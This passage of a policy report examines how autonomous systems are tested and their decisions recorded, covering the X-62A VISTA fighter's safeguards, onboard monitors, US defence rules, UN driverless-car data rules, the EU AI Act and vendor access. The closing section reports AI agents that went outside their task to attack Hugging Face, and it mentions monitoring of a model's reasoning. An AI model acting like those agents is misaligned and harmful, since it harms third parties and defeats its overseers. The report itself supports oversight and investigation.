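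Their example of a machine is an autonomous fighter that can already carry out several kinds of mission. Testers first certify it only for reconnaissance. While it flies real reconnaissance missions, it records what it would have done with its other abilities, such as jamming enemy equipment. If those recorded decisions are good enough, testers allow it to jam targets, but a person has to approve each attack. With more evidence, they can reduce the supervision or add a riskier ability.

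The software can stay fixed throughout testing, unlike the doctor, who learns on the job. The plan depends on built-in recording, because outside observers cannot see decisions that the aircraft does not carry out.

The comparison with doctors is weakest when testers infer one ability from another. A supervisor who sees a doctor judge routine cases well has some reason to expect good judgement in harder ones, because both draw on the same knowledge. A fighter may use separate networks to find targets and to attack them, so good reconnaissance is little evidence that it will attack well. Records of unexecuted attacks are more relevant, but they come from reconnaissance routes and do not show how an enemy would respond to a real attack. They can help testers decide whether a supervised trial is reasonable, but they cannot replace the trial. Human approval makes the trial safe only if the person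 has the time and information to judge each attack.

### Machine learning in a fighter

The US Air Force Test Pilot School has used several of these safeguards together on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Machine-learning agents flew it 12 times in December 2022, according to Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. Agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme practised dogfights and those from an Air Force Research Laboratory programme fought at longer range, both against simulated opponents.

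In the test flights described in Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* (2023), a specially trained safety pilot in the back seat flies the jet to the right height and speed. The person in front loads an agent from a tablet, and a button gives the agent control. The safety pilot can switch the agent off at any time, which returns the jet to its normal F-16 controls.

A separate system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the agent, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, says things still seem to be going wrong at first and then slowly improve. He also says every test point so far has been "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

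The agents had to pass other tests before they flew. In early simulations they beat human pilots, but they had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. Developers added these rules, and live flights began only once the agents routinely flew safely in simulation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Shield AI tests its agents in simulation, then on real aircraft hardware, and finally in supervised flight, according to its *Autonomy for the World*. The X-62A can also act as its own simulator, so engineers can use the aircraft itself to try a change on the ground.

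*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. Edwards AFB says the team could in some cases fly a new version within 14 hours. An official from the laboratory's programme credits the safety trips for this speed. They had protected the aircraft since the 1990s and did not depend on the agent being right. However, because the software changed so much, the 21 flights cannot be counted as 21 tests of the same system.

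In September 2023, the X-62A fought a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. It began with defensive manoeuvres, then attacked, and finally flew nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 mph. At that closing speed, the aircraft would cover 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, so a safety pilot would have had very little time to correct a bad decision.

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, and Defense News (2024) reports that they never had to take over. Neither source gives the number of automatic safety trips, which would also have cut the agents' decisions short. Officials declined to say how often the agents won. The public record is therefore good evidence that the safeguards worked, but it contains little about how well anyone predicted the agents' decisions. After the 2022 flights, the DARPA programme's manager reported no major problems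 but "some differences" from simulation.

Safe test flights were also not enough for certification. In April 2024, the school's commandant said there was still no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024).

### Real targets and aircraft without pilots

In April 2026, the X-62A's agents began to use data from a real sensor. An infrared pod tracked a T-38 jet, and an agent used the data to steer the X-62A into position to intercept the jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 successful intercepts in eight flights but does not give the number of attempts, so readers cannot work out a success rate.

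According to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the school ran a second programme in the same month. This programme put another company's agent on the aircraft and tested improved safety rules that stop an autonomous vehicle from breaking limits set by its users. The engineers finished the ground tests for both programmes within three months.

Uncrewed aircraft, such as the YFQ-44A that flew in February 2026, have no seat for a safety pilot. Someone on the ground can take over by radio, but only while the link works. In *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance*, Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues (2015) therefore put their monitor, the Watchdog, on board and designed it to handle a lost link. Range staff set its limits, such as forbidden areas, a minimum distance from other vehicles and a maximum bank angle. They can add or change forbidden areas during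 a flight.

In trials at the US Army's Aberdeen Test Center, testers deliberately made a small uncrewed aircraft's software break the limits, and the Watchdog overrode it. Their radio system sends safety messages first and drops less important data when the link is overloaded. If the link is poor when the Watchdog takes over, the ground team may lose the telemetry needed to explain the takeover, unless the aircraft also stores that data on board.

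## Who must record this data, and who may see it?

A test team can end a run when the truck's recorder fails, but only if the truck has a recorder and the manufacturer lets the team read it. Both depend on laws, regulations and contracts.

When a truck stops for light brush that it should push through, an investigator can use the truck's list of detected objects to tell whether it misperceived the brush or made a bad decision. Without that list, the investigator would have to run the original images through the software again, which requires a copy of the software or the manufacturer's help. A rule that requires only inputs to be recorded may therefore give the manufacturer enough to find the cause, but not outside investigators.

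### Duties and advice in US defence

Directive 3000.09 sets binding policy for American weapons that can select and attack targets without an operator. Its testing provisions, as reprinted in the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook, require realistic tests, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". After a weapon's first operational tests, which check how it works in the conditions where troops will use it, "system data will be collected" and any further changes need more testing. The provisions do not specify which data, so a programme could arguably comply by collecting only hit rates and fault reports, which would not help explain individual decisions. The directive also doesn't cover autonomous supply trucks, although the guidebook recommends applying its principles to all autonomous systems.

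The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) does cover the truck, because it governs operational testing of the AI-enabled and autonomous systems the department buys. Test organisations must collect data on how well a system can "perceive its environment, process associated logic, and engage in mission-relevant tasks", which roughly matches perception, reasoning and selection. They must also document unexpected outcomes and evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions.

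These duties concern the system's general abilities, not its individual decisions. A finding that the truck recognises 97% of bushes would be evidence about its perception, but an investigator could not use it to explain a particular stop. The investigator would need the object list from that run, and the manual lets the test organisation decide whether to keep these lists.

The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. It therefore does not cover a language-model agent or a drone that learned to fly through reinforcement learning. The department's director of operational testing can approve exceptions for programmes under the director's oversight.

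The department's clearest recommendation to record intermediate steps is its advice on cognitive instrumentation in the 2025 guidebook, which "is not a directive". The department refers readers to a companion guidebook for advice on testing the AI components themselves. That is also guidance, so neither guidebook requires a programme manager to include the instrumentation.

### What a driverless car has to store

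Many cars already carry event data recorders. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary of work for the UK government, point out that these typically record only crashes severe enough to set off the airbags, so a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may leave no recording. A rule for these recorders in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also leaves out the location, date and time of the event, so investigators need other evidence to match a recording to a crash.

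On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They require vehicles to carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) and to make safety-relevant data available for oversight, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

The DSSAD logs the time of certain events, such as when the automated system starts, stops, leaves the conditions it was designed for, or falls back to a safe state. When a trigger such as a collision occurs, it also saves a series of measurements, including vehicle dynamics and sensor information, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that an April 2026 correction made camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the UN working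 party on automated vehicles adopted amendments to the draft rules before the June vote.

Seven seconds of recording before impact would have been enough for the Uber crash in Tempe, where the car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. In the Cruise collision in San Francisco, the taxi finally stopped 8.8 seconds after impact, so seven seconds of images after impact would have missed the last 1.8 seconds before it stopped, unless another trigger had extended the recording.

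Images alone would not have explained the Tempe crash, because the software kept changing the pedestrian's label and discarding her earlier positions. A list of detected objects would have revealed the changing labels. In February 2026, the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK made a proposal about "detected objects", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026). If a car stores such a list with its labels, investigators can compare it with the images and find many perception errors. To identify a bad choice, they would usually also need to know what the software concluded from the objects and which options it considered.

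The DSSAD has a narrower purpose. Chen and Hynd write that its measurements help answer "what happened?" and "how did the ADS [automated driving system] respond?" The event log also shows whether the software or a person was in control, which can determine who is legally liable in Great Britain. When drafting their specification, Chen and Hynd divided possible data into "must haves" and "nice to haves" and weighed its usefulness against the burden on manufacturers.

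The DSSAD is of limited use to testers because only certain events trigger a recording. If a car stops gently for what it classifies as a boulder, there is no collision or emergency, so the car may save no images of the stop. Test teams therefore need their own recorder, even if the car's DSSAD complies with the rules.

The UN rules also require manufacturers to monitor and report on their vehicles in service. They can do some of this monitoring without seeing the vehicles' decisions. The European Commission tested simple warning signs on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to an October 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883. A regulator could use this measure to notice that a fleet follows other cars too closely, but would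 need other data to find out why.

### Adopted but not yet in force

The UN forum adopted two parallel texts. According to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, Regulation 185 is legally binding in places where regulators approve vehicles before sale, including the EU, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a group that includes the US, Canada and China, and each country decides whether and how to put it into national law.

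The United Nations (2026) sent the draft of Regulation 185 to member countries on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027. This is later than WAM reported in June, when it said the rules should enter into force in about a month.

American manufacturers may have to wait longer for a binding rule. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and can notify the UN if it decides it cannot do so. Meanwhile, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that data recording is one of the possible topics and that the agency is taking comments until July 2027.

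Regulators are already discussing what the new rules leave out. In October 2026, Japan raised concerns about end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. Japan said that people can see little of how such a system decides, that its decisions are hard to reproduce, and that investigators have trouble finding the root cause of an accident. Japan has since proposed exploring explainability as a basis for finding root causes, which could lead to amendments to Regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

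Since an end-to-end system may have no object list to store, a rule could require keeping lossless images and a copy of the software for replay. It could also require the model to output a list of objects, but investigators would then have to check that the list reflected the information the model used when driving.

A new UN working group is due to take over the rules on data storage. It is scheduled to first meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its draft changes are due by January 2029.

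### The EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to allow the "automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and supervise its use. For most systems, the article does not specify whether an event includes the input, the intermediate steps or only the result. If a company that screens job applicants with AI logged only "application 4,107 rejected at 10:42", investigators could not tell whether the software misread the applicant's qualifications or applied the wrong criteria.

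The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a police database. They must log when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Investigators can therefore examine a false match, but the Act does not require the system to keep the image of a wanted person it failed to recognise.

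Companies must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. This is longer than Anthropic's 30-day default in 2025. The requirement would apply to a language-model agent only if it counts as high-risk, for example because a company uses it to choose whom to hire.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that performs a safety function in regulated products such as lifts. The Act excludes purely military systems and leaves road vehicles mainly to vehicle law, so Article 12 would not directly cover the supply truck in army or civilian service.

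| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires | Could an investigator tell flawed perception from a bad choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding for US weapon systems | Unspecified "system data" | Only if the programme chose to keep more |
| Manual 5000.101 | Binding within the US Department of Defense, with exclusions | Data on the ability to perceive, process and act | Only if testers kept it for each decision |
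| 2025 guidebooks | Advice | Nothing; the autonomy guidebook recommends recording internal steps | Yes, if a programme followed the advice fully |
| UN rules on automated driving | Adopted in June 2026; Regulation 185 not yet in force | Timed events, with measurements and images around triggers | Sometimes, with an object list or a replay; not from the event log alone |
| AI Act, Article 12 | In law, but postponed | Automatic logs of events, with few details for most systems | Not from a log that contains only events and times |

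### When a vendor refuses

Testers need access to a system's records to use them. In 2020, Porter and colleagues reported that some defence programmes had refused to share their decision logic with testers, or to let anyone instrument their systems. Testers then have to infer a decision model from the system's behaviour, even if the software contains rules they could have read.

Vendors may worry about trade secrets, since a competitor who obtained a trained network could copy years of work. This is a good reason to limit who sees the data, but the truck can still record it. An enemy could also search decision records for a branch that halts a convoy, and Manual 5000.101 requires tests of whether attackers can extract information from a system or poison its data. Encrypting the records and authorising only a few people to read them would reduce the security risk.

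Cost is a weaker objection to recording the intermediate steps. These records take up far less space than the truck's images, so a vendor who wants to save money can keep fewer images and still log every label. But adding the instrumentation to finished software may be expensive, which is a reason to ask for it early.

Sometimes the company that sells the vehicle doesn't have the information either. In October 2026, a UK paper examined whether regulators could approve an automated driving system separately from the vehicle, as they do with tyres and lights. One independent audit could then serve several vehicle types. But the paper warned that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Without that information, a manufacturer might be unable to explain a decision its vehicle had made.

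### Contracts and interfaces

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 requires programme managers to make sure that testers get the relevant training data, trained models, technical specifications and data rights. But the manual binds only the department's staff, and vendors must provide only what their contracts require. The department therefore tells its test organisations to help shape those contracts. It suggests that they include access to the developer's computing environment, the network's design and learned parameters, the training methods, and software emulations.

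With these, a team could replay a decision and investigate whether the training data caused it. The suggestions do not mention records of individual decisions, although the list is not meant to be complete. A contract for the truck should therefore also require:

- the full decision record from every run, including the object list and the options considered;
- a runnable copy of each software version, kept for as long as anyone may need to investigate it;
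- permission for testers to attach their own recorder.

The buyer should ask for all this before choosing a vendor, while competitors can still offer better terms. Afterwards, only the chosen vendor can supply the data, so it can charge more.

Standard interfaces can reduce how much a vendor has to reveal. If the truck's perception module sends its object list to the planner in a published format, testers can copy each message and see that the truck labelled the bush a boulder, without seeing how the network produced that label. The Department of Defense recommends open architectures for systems with black-box components. For driverless cars, a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would make stored data retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard. Drivers could see on the car's display when the automated system had been on or off, but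 data-protection rules could restrict access to the exact times.

This kind of interface works only if the software has separate parts. For an end-to-end system, testers need either access to the model itself or someone to run it for them.

### Testing on the vendor's computers

A vendor who will not hand over a network may still let testers use it on the vendor's own computers. The team can then run its replay experiments on the images of the bush.

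The team has to make sure that it is testing the same software that runs in the truck. It can do this by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if anyone alters the file. The settings and the connecting software need the same check.

When the vendor hosts the test at its site and on its computers, it could also save the test data. Manual 5000.101 requires testers to withhold a separate set of test data from developers, who could otherwise tune the system to it. The team can use this data once and then replace it, or have an independent organisation run the computers so that neither side sees the other's secrets. The manual provides for a "trusted agent" to help maintain the test data, but not for this wider role.

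Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, government authorities will be able to request logs and see training data. They will be able to obtain source code only if they need it to check compliance and have found other tests and documents insufficient. This limit protects trade secrets, but it could delay an investigation that needs the code from the start.

### Outside evaluators and AI developers

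The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows how much outsiders can learn when a developer cooperates. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt could read the agents' messages and reasoning, so they could distinguish the agents' false belief about the scoring from their choice to go outside their task. If they had only had a list of network connections and times, they could have established that an attack took place, but not what the agents believed.

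OpenAI invited the investigators and decided what they could access. They could not examine the agents' training or run the main model, so they could not test where the agents' motives came from. OpenAI had reasons to restrict access to a model that had just taken part in an attack, but it could have let the investigators submit prompts to a copy on an isolated computer without giving them the model.

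The UK AI Security Institute faced a different restriction in its monitoring tests on GPT-6 Astra. For a time, it could not use another company's model to check Astra's full reasoning. Access agreements should therefore state which tools evaluators may use, as well as which files they may open.

Voluntary access also makes it harder to compare developers. If one company shares its models' full reasoning and another shares only summaries, evaluators will probably find more problems with the first company's models, even if they behave better. Publishing the terms of access with the results would help readers allow for this. The report on the Hugging Face attack included some of these terms.
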